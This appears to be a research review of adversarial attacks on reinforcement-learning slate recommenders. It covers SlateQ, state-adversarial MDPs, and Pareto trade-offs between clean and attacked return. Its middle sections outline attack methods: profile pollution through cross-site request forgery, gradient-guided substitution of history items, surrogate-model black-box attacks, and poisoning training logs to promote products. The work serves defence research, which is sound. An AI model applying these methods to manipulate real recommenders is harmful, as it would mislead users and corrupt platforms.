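# Adversarial robustness and recommendation quality in slate-based reinforcement learning

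## Slates, user states and long-term reward

A slate recommender shows a user several items at once, such as a row of films or a screen of products. The set or ordered list of k items shown at one step is called a slate. Most recommenders rank items by the immediate response they predict, usually a click. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It can train a recommender to pursue longer-term goals, such as increasing the time a user spends over a whole session.

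Such a recommender depends on data about its users, mostly a log of what they clicked, watched or bought. Some of the log may be false, because bots click, sellers buy their own products to make them look popular, and people get into other people's accounts. Engineers can prepare for this with adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs perturbed to hurt it, or with a penalty that stands in for such inputs. But a recommender trained to withstand false data may do worse on genuine data. No published study appears to report performance on both falsified and genuine user data for a slate recommender trained this way with reinforcement learning. The evidence has to come from related settings: control tasks such as moving simulated robots, recommenders with adversarial training but no long-term planning, and bandits, which are simpler algorithms that learn a ranking from clicks.

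### A recommender as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent (here the recommender) is in a state s, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include all relevant information about the past.

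For a slate recommender, the state is the user state, a numerical summary of the user that usually comes from the interaction history. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain et al., 2019) lists its typical components as the context of the visit, fixed features such as demographics, and summaries of earlier recommendations and the user's responses to them. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025) adds the time the user still has to spend. No system observes the user's actual state of mind, so *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (Deffayet, Thonet et al., 2023) uses a "belief encoder", a recurrent neural network that reads the items and clicks from each past slate and produces a state vector.

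*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (Sunehag, Evans and colleagues, 2015) introduced and named the slate-MDP, in which each action is a slate, or tuple of items. The agent offers the slate but does not control which item takes effect. The user picks one item or ignores them all, and the next state depends on the user's response.

The reward r measures engagement, for example minutes watched or the number of clicks. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and the return is the discounted sum

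r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the immediate response counts, and the recommender is called myopic. Deffayet and colleagues use γ = 0.8 in their experiments, so a click five slates from now counts about a third as much as a click today (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A policy π is the rule that assigns a slate, or a probability for each slate, to every user state. Its value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-value of a slate A in state s is the expected return if the recommender shows A now and follows π afterwards:

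Q(s,A) = R(s,A) + γ Σ P(s′|s,A) V(s′)

Here R(s,A) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Given the Q-value of every slate, a recommender can improve on π by showing the slate with the highest value. Learning algorithms estimate Q-values from experience. After each step, they move the old estimate slightly towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. SARSA estimates the Q-values of the policy that produced the data, while Q-learning estimates those of the best policy, which requires finding the best next slate at every update.

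### Why slates are hard

The first difficulty is the number of actions. A recommender that fills 10 ordered places from a catalogue of 1,000 items has 1,000 × 999 × … × 991 possible slates, or about 9.6 × 10²⁹. If order does not matter, dividing by 10! leaves about 2.6 × 10²³. Trying every ordered slate once in a single user state would take some 30 trillion years at a billion slates a second, so trial and error over whole slates is infeasible. A learning method has to generalize from one slate to others. It also has to find a good slate quickly, within tens of milliseconds in a production system, according to Ie and colleagues.

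Items on a slate also compete with each other. To say how, one needs a choice model, meaning the assumed probabilities with which a user picks each item on the slate, or none. A common form gives every item an appeal v(s,i), a positive number that depends on the user state, and gives the option of choosing nothing an appeal v(s,none). The user then picks item i with probability

P(i|s,A) = v(s,i) / (v(s,none) + Σⱼ v(s,j))

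where the sum runs over the items j on the slate. In the best-known case, the conditional logit model from economics, v is the exponential of the item's utility to the user. An item with appeal 2, alone against a "none" option with appeal 1, wins two times in three. Put a rival with appeal 1 beside it and it wins only half the time. So an extra item can make a slate worse, by drawing the user away from something more valuable. Sunehag and colleagues warned of this interference, and found in their simulations that agents which simply put together the individually best items did worse than agents that valued slates as wholes.

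This choice model does not account for the order of the items. Order does matter in some other models, such as the cascade model, where the user reads from the top and stops at the first item that appeals. Reordering the same ten items therefore changes the choice probabilities.

### The SlateQ decomposition

Ie and colleagues found a way to keep the competition between items and still avoid learning a value for each slate. Their method, SlateQ, rests on two assumptions:

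- **Single choice.** The user consumes at most one item from each slate. Choosing nothing counts as choosing a "null item" that is always present.
- **Dependence on the selection only.** The reward and the next user state depend on the item consumed, and the rest of the slate has no further influence on either.

The derivation is short. By the single-choice assumption, the expected reward of a slate is an average over what the user might pick, R(s,A) = Σᵢ P(i|s,A) R(s,A,i), and the probabilities of the next state average in the same way. By the other assumption, A drops out once i is known, so R(s,A,i) becomes R(s,i) and P(s′|s,A,i) becomes P(s′|s,i). Substituting both into the definition of the Q-value and collecting terms gives

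Q(s,A) = Σᵢ P(i|s,A) · [R(s,i) + γ Σ P(s′|s,i) V(s′)]

The bracket no longer mentions the slate. It is the item value, the expected long-term reward if the user consumes item i in state s. Writing it q(s,i), the result is

Q(s,A) = Σᵢ P(i|s,A) · q(s,i)

The sum includes the null item, whose term is zero if an ignored slate has no value. P captures all the competition between items, and a platform can estimate it from its click data. The learner needs only one value per item and state. When a user in state s consumes item i, yields reward r and then sees slate A′ in state s′, SARSA moves q(s,i) towards r + γ Σⱼ P(j|s′,A′) q(s′,j). The updated value applies to every slate that contains i.

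Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ in a simulator small enough for ordinary Q-learning to treat each slate as a separate action, with 3 places per slate, 10 candidate items at a time and 20 topics. Random slates gave an average return of 160.6 per session. Ordinary Q-learning reached 164.2 and SlateQ reached 170.7, and ordinary Q-learning took about six times as long to train as SlateQ.

How far the assumptions hold depends on the platform. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, give the same condition: an item-level MDP is valid when the remaining items don't affect reward or transition given the state and the selected item, and otherwise the whole collection has to be the action. A thumbnail that the user skips but remembers slightly violates this condition. For the single-choice assumption, *OneTrans-GSR*, a ByteDance paper on an e-commerce recommender,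 reports production logs in which 98.3% of slates drew at most one click and 99.99% at most one purchase.

Deffayet and colleagues are more sceptical of SlateQ. In their simulator, where users may click several of 10 items, SlateQ collected 206.5 clicks per 100 slates in the simplest setting, against 305.3 for their own method. When the simulated users also disliked slates with too much of one topic, SlateQ fell to 119.0, against 254.1. Their method did better even though only SlateQ was given the true click model. The comparison slightly disadvantages SlateQ because they ran its fastest and least exact version, but a drop in the diversity setting is expected of a method that values items one at a time. In Ie and colleagues' own simulator, SlateQ still beat the myopic recommender when its choice model was wrong.

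### From item values to a slate

Knowing the item values is not quite enough, because the recommender still has to find the slate with the largest sum. SlateQ's usual shortcut is top-k: multiply each item's appeal by its value, rank the items by v(s,i) · q(s,i), and show the best k. This is hardly more work than an ordinary ranking, but it can miss the best slate. Ie and colleagues give this case, for a slate of two:

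| Option | Appeal v | Item value q | v · q |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| b₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-k selects item a and one of the b's, a slate worth (1.6 + 1)/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.65. A slate of both b's is worth more, at 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Item a looks best on its own, but including it makes users less likely to choose a b, which is worth more when chosen.

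The loss here is small, but it has no upper limit. Suppose "none" has appeal 0.01, one item has appeal 0.01 and value 1, and another has appeal 1 and value 0.02. For a slate of one, top-k picks the second item because it scores 0.02 against 0.01. That slate is worth about 0.02, while a slate with the first item would be worth 0.5. Such extremes may be rare in practice. Ie and colleagues also turn the search for the exact optimum under this choice model into a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of items.

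In their main simulation, the exact method had an average return of 174.6, compared with 169.0 for top-k slates from the same kind of training, 166.3 for a myopic recommender and 159.2 for random slates. Top-k thus kept slightly under two thirds of the exact method's improvement over random. They also used top-k on YouTube, in a three-week live test against a highly tuned myopic system. The user state there came from past history and responses plus fixed attributes, exactly as in the production model, and users who received the long-term recommendations had sessions with more engagement time. Top-k over item values has therefore worked at scale, and it depends on the user state s through both the appeal and the item value.

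### Generating whole slates

The alternative is to value the slate as a whole. Deffayet and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses its input into a short vector and the other, the decoder, reconstructs the input from that vector. They train it on logged slates and their clicks, using vectors of 16 or 32 dimensions, and then freeze the decoder. The reinforcement learning agent reads the user state and outputs a point in the compressed, or latent, space. The decoder turns that point into a slate by taking the most likely item for each place. The agent therefore chooses 16 or 32 continuous numbers instead of one slate out of 10²⁹, and the method needs neither a choice model nor the single-choice assumption. It needs a latent space smooth enough for the agent to search, though, and Deffayet and colleagues had to give up some reconstruction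 accuracy to get one. *HiGR* (2025), a framework from the Chinese company Tencent, has a related two-stage design for industrial use, in which a planner produces a sequence of preference vectors for the slate and a generator turns each vector into an item.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes the system behind ByteDance's log figures, which shows where industrial practice stood in November 2026. A single network takes in the user's behaviour history and a pool of candidates (product cards, short videos, livestreams and advertisements) and builds the slate one item at a time, choosing each item in light of those already placed. ByteDance trains it by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores complete slates for clicks, orders and sales and is not used in serving. To account for long-term value, the reward also includes the predicted chance of a repeat purchase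 within 14 days. This score uses SlateQ's item-wise sum, because repeat purchases are too rare and too slow to train on whole slates. In online tests against the previous system, sales value per user rose by 2.63% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%. Because the reinforcement learning takes place within one slate at a time and long-term value is part of the reward, results about sequences of user states apply less directly to this system than to SlateQ, but it relies just as much on the user's logged behaviour.

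### When the user state is false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, the standard model of an agent that acts on false information, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They developed it for video games and simulated robots. The model adds an attacker ν to an ordinary MDP, which replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s) before the agent sees it. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. For example, a car with a hacked position sensor would steer according to the false position and could hit a wall near its true one.

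With a slate recommender, the user takes the place of the wall. If the true state is s and the recommender receives s̃ = ν(s), a top-k recommender ranks items by v(s̃,i) · q(s̃,i) and shows the resulting slate Ã. The user, whose tastes have not changed, picks from it with probabilities P(i|s,Ã). Under SlateQ's assumptions the value of the policy under this attacker therefore satisfies

V(s) = Σᵢ P(i|s,Ã) · [R(s,i) + γ Σ P(s′|s,i) V(s′)]

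The false state appears only in the choice of Ã, and everything else in the formula refers to the real user.

The model restricts ν(s) to a perturbation set B(s), which contains all the false states the attacker can make the recommender see in place of s. Without this restriction, the attacker could substitute any state and the problem would be hopeless. A perturbation budget ε usually sets the size of B(s). *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the common choice for control tasks, in which the attacker may shift every coordinate of the state by at most ε at every step. For a recommender, it might be more natural for ε to count fake clicks and for B(s) to contain every user state that a history with up to ε fake clicks could produce.

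Zhang and colleagues' model also fits recommenders imperfectly because it assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule and chooses each false state from the current state alone. In a recommender, fake clicks stay in the log, so one inserted today keeps affecting the user state until the history window moves past it or the encoder discounts it. The model covers attacks on a trained recommender in use, not poisoning, where false data corrupts the training itself. It also differs from the older robust MDP, where the agent sees the true state but the environment may behave worse than expected. For slates, the older model would suit a change in users' habits better than a falsified log.

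Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed policy, the strongest attacker's effect is well defined and that one can in principle compute it by repeatedly choosing the most harmful false state in B(s) and updating the values. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, and sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

### Clean return, attacked return and the Pareto front

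These definitions give three numbers for one policy π:

- **Clean return** is the expected return when the recommender sees true user states.
- **Attacked return** is the expected return when a stated attacker ν perturbs the states.
- **Worst-case return** is the attacked return under the strongest attacker that the perturbation set allows.

Papers on control tasks often call the first two "natural" and "robust" returns, as does *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). Its results also show why an attacked return means little unless the attacker is specified. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy with ordinary training had a clean return of 3,081. Random noise within the budget reduced it only to 2,923, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 79 with the same budget.

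An attack can raise a policy's return. A Hopper policy that Li and colleagues had trained adversarially scored 2,101 on true states and 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks. The worst-case return cannot exceed the clean return as long as the attacker can leave the state unchanged. But experimenters can only try the attacks they have, so the lowest attacked return in a table is an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a stronger attack might produce a lower one.

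The gap between clean and worst-case return does not settle which policy is better. A recommender that showed every user the same ten popular items would have no gap at all, since no false state could change its slate, and it would serve most people poorly. One has to look at both returns together. The Pareto front is the set of policies for which neither clean nor attacked return can rise without the other falling. Take four imaginary policies, and let the strongest attacker be the stated one:

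| Policy | Clean return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 20 |
| X | 80 | 60 |
| Y | 75 | 50 |
| Z | 70 | 60 |

W and X are on the front. Y is not, because X has higher clean and worst-case returns. Z is also off the front, because X matches its worst-case return and has a higher clean return. However, no policy in the table is strictly better than Z on both measures, so Z is called weakly Pareto optimal.

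The distinction matters for training. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the older robust model, considers an agent that faces several possible environments and maximises the lowest of its returns. Every solution is weakly Pareto optimal, but some are not Pareto optimal. This reasoning depends only on the returns, so it also applies to a recommender that faces honest and falsified states. There the worst-case return is always the lower of the two, and X and Z tie under a method that maximises only that return. The method may therefore select Z and lose 10 points of clean return without gaining any protection. Andam and colleagues instead maximise clean return subject to a minimum worst-case return. Their rule selects X when the minimum is 60 and W when it is 20.

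## How a perturbed user state changes the slate

The harm from a false user state depends first on which false states an attacker can produce. An attacker might tamper with the user's interaction history or with the embedding, the vector of numbers that the recommender computes from that history.

### What an attacker can reach

Profile pollution means changing a real user's history. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways to do it: malware, code injected into unprotected web pages, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended. Researchers had already used forged requests to manipulate histories on YouTube. The attacker needs no access to the platform's servers, and the false clicks enter the log along with the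 real ones.

Changing the embedding directly would normally require access to the platform's machines while they compute recommendations, and anyone with that access could probably just replace the slate. Choosing a harmful change also requires knowledge of the model's weights (white-box access). The user's history is therefore the more realistic target for an outsider.

A polluted history can mislead a trained recommender, which *CheatAgent* (2025) calls evasion. It can also poison the next round of training, because platforms retrain on their logs.

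Many experiments perturb embeddings anyway, mainly because histories are hard to search. A history is a list of discrete items, which can be replaced but not changed gradually. In MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, the average history has 165 films from a catalogue of about 3,400, so there are about 158 billion ways to replace two films in one history. An embedding varies continuously, so a single gradient calculation finds the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. Attacks designed for image recognition therefore work with little modification.

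Yue and colleagues use the embedding as a stepping stone to a real history. Their attack has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the embedding of each item in the history.
2. Pick the items with the largest gradients, up to a fixed number z.
3. Shift each of these embeddings in the harmful direction, and substitute the real item whose embedding points most nearly the same way. The substitute must also be similar enough to the original item, which makes the change harder to spot.

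The attack still assumes white-box access, which is meant to test it without other influences and give defences a harder test. An outsider may not need this access. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, send made-up histories to a recommender, collect the ranked lists it returns and train a copy to reproduce them. They then use the copy to work out the false items. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, although the attack must still act through the user's history.

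Experiments on embeddings usually perturb the user state within a solid region around the true state, whereas z false items can produce only a finite set of scattered points. If the region contains all of these points, a recommender that withstands every perturbation in the region also withstands the false items. But the region also contains states that no history could produce, and protecting against those may reduce clean return without any benefit. If even one false click moves the state outside the region, the experiment does not cover a real attack.

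### From the state to the cut

A top-k recommender that reads a false state can misjudge each item twice, in its appeal v and in its item value q. It ranks by the product, so if the appeal is off by Δv and the item value by Δq, the score is off by

q · Δv + v · Δq + Δv · Δq

An error in item value therefore does more to the score of an appealing item than to that of an unappealing one.

Most of these errors have no effect. If the order of a slate does not matter, all that counts is which items fall on either side of the cut between the k-th and the (k+1)-th place. Let m be the margin, the difference between the scores of those two items, and suppose that no score moves by more than M. In the worst case an item on the slate falls by M while an item outside it rises by M, which narrows the gap between them by 2M. So the slate cannot change if

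M < m/2

In *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability*, Urmian, Liu and Khalil (2026) prove this half-margin rule for a wider class of recommenders, which fill the slate one place at a time and may take the items already chosen into account when scoring each candidate. For these recommenders, the margin has to hold at every place, and the rule then guarantees that the slate keeps the same items in the same order.

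The rule also gives a safe perturbation budget. If shifting the state by ε changes each score by at most Lε, then any shift smaller than m/(2L), where m is the margin, doesn't change the slate. A designer can try to increase this budget by widening the margin or making the scores less sensitive to the state. Some training penalties are designed to widen the margin directly.

### An example with three items

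Suppose a slate has two places, the option of choosing nothing has appeal 1 and value 0, and there are three items:

| Item | Appeal v | Item value q | True score v · q | Score in the false state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

In the true state, the recommender shows a and b. By SlateQ's formula, this slate is worth (10 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 1) = 3.5. In the false state, c ranks above b, so the recommender shows a and c. The user's tastes have not changed, so this slate's true value is (10 + 1)/4 = 2.75, a loss of 21%.

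The margin at the cut is 4 − 1 = 3, and both errors are 1.6, just over half of it. With errors of 1.4, b would score 2.6 and c 2.4, and the loss would be zero. The loss appears suddenly, once opposing errors each exceed half the margin. The direction of the errors also matters, because b would still have beaten c if both scores had risen by 1.6. An attacker who can aim the errors is therefore more dangerous than random noise of the same size.

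When two items have equal appeal, small errors can cause only small losses by swapping them. Items b and c have the same appeal, so the swap leaves the denominator at 4 and the loss is the margin divided by 4. If c had been worth 3.9, errors of just over 0.05 could have caused the swap, but the loss would have been less than 1%.

The loss can be large when appeals differ. Suppose c is replaced with an item d, such as a clickbait video, that has appeal 10 and item value 0.35. Its score of 3.5 is just below b's. If the false state raises d's estimated item value to 0.41, its score rises to 4.1 and it takes b's place. Most users then choose d over a, and the slate is worth 13.5/13 ≈ 1.04, a loss of 70%. A swap can also improve the slate, since top-k sometimes misses the best slate even with the true state. A recommender that searched for the exact best slate would avoid the mistake with d, because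 even under the false state it would value a and d together at only about 1.08. For that recommender, the relevant margin is between the best slate and the second best.

All these figures describe one false state followed by true ones, so false clicks that stay in the history may cost more.

### Recommenders that generate whole slates

An agent that works in a latent space lacks the single cutoff of a top-k recommender. In Deffayet and colleagues' design, each of the slate's ten positions has its own margin between the top-scoring item and the runner-up, and all ten margins depend on the one latent point that the agent chooses from the user state. A small shift in that state may cross several margins at once and replace several items, where the same shift might have replaced one item or none in a top-k recommender.

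However, the replacements may be close substitutes, because the latent space is smooth by design and nearby points should decode to similar slates. No one appears to have measured which effect is stronger. In systems that build a slate item by item, like ByteDance's, a wrong first item can also influence every later choice.

### How often noisy scores change a slate

Urmian and colleagues counted how often adding random noise to candidates' scores changed the set of top items. They scored candidates from OULAD (records of Open University students), MovieLens-25M and Amazon reviews of musical instruments. Before adding the noise, they scaled the scores in each pool of candidates to a standard deviation of 1.

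| Noise, in standard deviations | OULAD | MovieLens | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.7% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.05 | 37.2% | 41.0% | 26.6% |
| 0.10 | 60.3% | 65.3% | 49.4% |
| 0.20 | not tested | 87.5% | 75.2% |

Noise a twentieth as large as the normal spread of scores changed between a quarter and two fifths of the slates, because the last item on a slate and the first item left off have similar scores. On OULAD, the median gap between the two was 0.058.

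The changes were usually small too. Urmian and colleagues also report the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two slates share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Their controlled tests used slates of ten, for which swapping one item gives a similarity of 9/11 ≈ 0.82. In one MovieLens condition, 41% of slates changed and the average similarity across all slates was 0.921. That implies an average of about 0.81 for the slates that changed, so nearly all of them must have lost just one item.

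That condition used an "anchor", a second, fixed set of scores that made up three quarters of the final score. Anchoring reduced the share of changed slates by 53 to 81%, mostly because the noise affected only the remaining quarter. Noise of 0.20 with the anchor was therefore equivalent to noise of 0.05 without it, and both changed 41.0% of MovieLens slates. An anchor helps only if the attacker cannot move it, for instance because it does not depend on recent clicks, but such an anchor would also respond less to real changes in taste.

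For independent noise with standard deviation σ and n candidates, Urmian and colleagues prove that the probability of a changed slate is at most

k(n − k) · exp(−m²/4σ²)

The factor k(n − k) is the number of pairs with one item on the slate and one outside it, any of which might swap. The bound is conservative. With 100 candidates, 10 places on the slate, a margin of 0.70 and noise of 0.12, the bound on the probability of a change is about 18%, but the slate changed in 1.2% of 32,000 trials.

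The half-margin rule is even more conservative. Urmian and colleagues tested it on a recommender that also considers diversity and fills its slate one place at a time. On OULAD, the median of its smallest margin was 0.0007. With noise of 0.001, the rule certified no slates, although 98.8% kept the same items and 65.7% kept the same order. On EdNet, a log of students answering practice questions, the figures were 82.3% and 42.8%. The rule never certified a slate that then changed, but it fails to certify most stable slates.

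These experiments apply directly to the last step of a top-k slate recommender, which selects items by their scores. They do not cover the earlier step, in which false clicks change those scores. The percentages also do not estimate lost return, because the noise was random and a changed slate may be worth almost as much as the original.

### Attacks on reinforcement learning recommenders

The closest experiments on attacks against a reinforcement learning recommender are in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The target was PGPR, an agent that starts from a user and moves through a network of products, features and past purchases to find items to recommend. Paths have a maximum length of four, and the best ten items form the recommendation. The data were Amazon reviews of beauty products, mobile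 phones and clothing from 1996 to 2014, with 10,000 users from each category.

The attacks changed the embeddings that the trained agent read, with full access to the model. Three were versions of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the gradient: one changed only the most sensitive coordinate, another shifted every coordinate by the same amount, and the third scaled the whole gradient to a fixed length. JSMA and DeepFool, two further attacks from image recognition, used the gradients of the agent's actions. Quality is measured here by NDCG, a score that is higher when items the user really went on to choose appear near the top of the list, and by the hit ratio, the percentage of users with at least one such item in their top ten. The results for beauty products were:

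| Attack | NDCG | Change | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.654 | | 13.993 |
| Most sensitive coordinate, ε = 0.1 | 2.695 | −42% | 6.599 |
| Every coordinate, ε = 0.5 | 2.830 | −39% | 7.351 |
| Fixed length, ε = 1.0 | 4.567 | −2% | 13.751 |
| JSMA | 2.984 | −36% | 8.254 |
| DeepFool | 3.280 | −30% | 9.548 |

The values of ε cannot be compared between rows, because each version measures the size of a change differently. They also do not translate into a number of false clicks. Cao and colleagues allow large changes because nobody could check the embeddings of so many users by eye, as they could a picture.

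Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) extended the work in a journal article, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems*. For beauty products, they repeat the attacked figures exactly but give a clean NDCG of 5.449 instead of 4.654, which would raise the largest loss from 42% to 51%. The older baseline looks more reliable, because both papers describe the fixed-length attack as nearly harmless, which is true against 4.654, but the loss would be 16% against 5.449. In the other categories, changing the most sensitive coordinate reduced NDCG by 40% for phones and 43% for clothing, and shifting every coordinate reduced it by 30% and 53%.

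Wang and colleagues also tried a milder kind of false state, swapping part of one state with the matching part of another, which reduced NDCG by only about 2%. They suggest that the swapped states still resembled those the agent normally receives. This smaller effect is a reason not to read the 42% as the likely effect of a polluted history, but it does not show that realistic false states are safe, because they did not choose the swaps to do the most harm.

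Larger budgets mostly did more damage, but for phones, the attack on every coordinate became less effective as ε rose above 0.1, and the fixed-length attack stayed weak even at ε = 20. The strongest possible attack can't become less effective with a larger budget, because it could still use any perturbation the smaller budget allows. These one-step attacks therefore understate the worst case for the same embeddings.

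Attacking less often could work almost as well. Both teams tried attacking only the steps where the agent's first choice was much more probable than its second, and a third to a half of the steps was enough for a large drop in quality. Attacking at random steps lowered quality less. This is surprising, since decisions with large margins are the hardest to overturn, but presumably they are also the ones where a wrong choice lowers quality the most.

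As a defence, the researchers trained a neural network to detect attacks from the agent's actions. For beauty products, it caught 89.0% of the examples from the attack on the most sensitive coordinate, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct. It also caught 84.0% of the DeepFool examples without having trained on them. It caught only 11.9% of the examples from the fixed-length attack, but that matters little because the attack had so little effect. A more serious weakness is that detection fell to 40.1% when the attacker struck only 11.8% of the time. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If half the test examples were attacks, the figures imply that the detector flags about 8% of normal behaviour. On a platform where 1% of behaviour was under attack, only about one alarm in ten would be real.

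These experiments show that a slate recommender trained by reinforcement learning can be fragile when its user state is false. They do not measure long-term return, because no user responds to the changed recommendations. Neither team trained an agent to resist the attacks.

### Polluted histories

In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the more realistic kind of access, though on recommenders that predict the next item without reinforcement learning. They altered 10% of the training histories, using a reinforcement learning program to choose which items to replace with a product they wanted to promote. They replaced at most two items in each altered MovieLens history and at most one in each altered history of beauty purchases. They then trained two standard recommenders, NARM and BERT4Rec, on the altered data and counted how many users had the product in their top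 ten recommendations.

| Data | Recommender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.3% | 15.0% |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| MovieLens-20M | NARM | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| MovieLens-20M | BERT4Rec | 0.5% | 26.3% |

These results are for products of medium popularity. Unpopular products were harder to promote. On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised the share of users who had them in their top ten from 0% to 4.5% with NARM and 7.1% with BERT4Rec. When Su and colleagues defended the recommenders with adversarial training designed by Yue and colleagues, the attack still put the product it was promoting in about 8% of top tens.

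Two false films in a history of 165 is a small change, but the attack alters a tenth of all histories, which is about 600 accounts in MovieLens-1M and would be millions on a large platform. The attack poisons the recommender by changing what it learns, so it can also affect users whose own histories are intact. The figures therefore do not measure what two false clicks would do to the live state of a slate agent.

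Overall accuracy also fell, though less than under the rival attacks. This is consistent with a swap at the cutoff, where a promoted product takes one place and most of the list stays the same. If so, how much a slate loses would depend mainly on the product. One that few people choose mostly just wastes a place, while one with high appeal and low long-term value, like item d above, also draws users away from the good items that remain.

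## When honest and falsified data call for different slates

Protection against false states need not reduce clean return if the same slate is best for all the users an attacker can make look alike, because the recommender can show them all that slate. If their best slates differ, the recommender has to give up some clean return or some protection, however well it is trained.

### Two users who look alike

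In this made-up example, a platform has three items and two equally common types of user. Item x suits type 1, item y suits type 2, and item z is acceptable to both. Users choose each item with probability proportional to its appeal, as in the choice model used with SlateQ. Each session lasts one step, so an item's value is its immediate reward.

| Option | Appeal | Reward if consumed |
|---|---|---|
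| Liked item (x for type 1, y for type 2) | 4 | 10 |
| Disliked item (y for type 1, x for type 2) | 1 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 6 |
| none | 1 | 0 |

The attacker can make either type look like the other, so each type's perturbation set contains both. Suppose first that the slate has one slot. Users take the liked item four times in five, so it is worth 8. The disliked item is worth 0, and z is worth 2/3 × 6 = 4.

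| One-slot policy | Clean return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Show the item that suits the apparent type | 8 | 0 |
| Always show z | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between x and y | 4 | 4 |

No policy can guarantee more than 4. The attacker can make every user look like type 1, so the recommender has to treat both types the same way. Item x is worth 8 to one type and 0 to the other, y is the reverse, and z is worth 4 to both. Every choice or random mixture of these items therefore averages 4 across the two types, so the worse-off type gets at most 4.

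Full protection halves the clean return here because the recommender lacks information, and a better learning algorithm would not help. More generally, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to them.

### No policy is best for everyone

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial MDP may have no such policy. The one-slot platform is an example. Always showing x guarantees 8 to type 1, always showing y guarantees 8 to type 2, and no policy guarantees 8 to both.

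Their own counterexample has three states arranged in a circle. At each step the agent either stays or moves on to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a return of 100. The attacker can present any state as any other. (The transitions printed in the paper conflict with its rewards, but the returns it reports fit this version.)

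| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns 100 from every state when it observes the true state, but the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. To guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must choose to stay no matter which state it is shown. It then also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, while the coin toss would have earned 50. So no policy is best from all three states under attack.

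The coin toss also shows that randomness can help. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one from every state. Here, no deterministic policy guarantees more than 33.67 from state 1.

A designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same problem for teams of agents. They propose maximising the average worst-case return across starting states, weighted by how often each occurs, and prove that some policy achieves this maximum if there are finitely many states and actions. A recommender with a fixed catalogue and histories of limited length meets that condition.

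Maximizing this average can harm a minority of users. If 60% of the platform's users were type 1, always showing x would guarantee an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. That is more than the 4 from always showing z, but type 2 users would get nothing.

The non-existence result covers policies that respond only to the current observation. An agent with memory may do better. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid with a target and several traps, where an attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. An agent without memory reached the target easily when there was no attack, but repeatedly ran into a trap under the strongest attack. It used exact tables of values, so the failure did not come from neural network error. A policy that used past observations and actions was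 robust to the same attacker.

Memory is a weaker defence for a recommender, because the false clicks are part of what it remembers.

### When the conflict disappears

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reached a more optimistic result by assuming that every false state in B(s) has the same optimal action as s, which they call the "consistency assumption of policy". They prove that, under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the strongest attacker, from every state.

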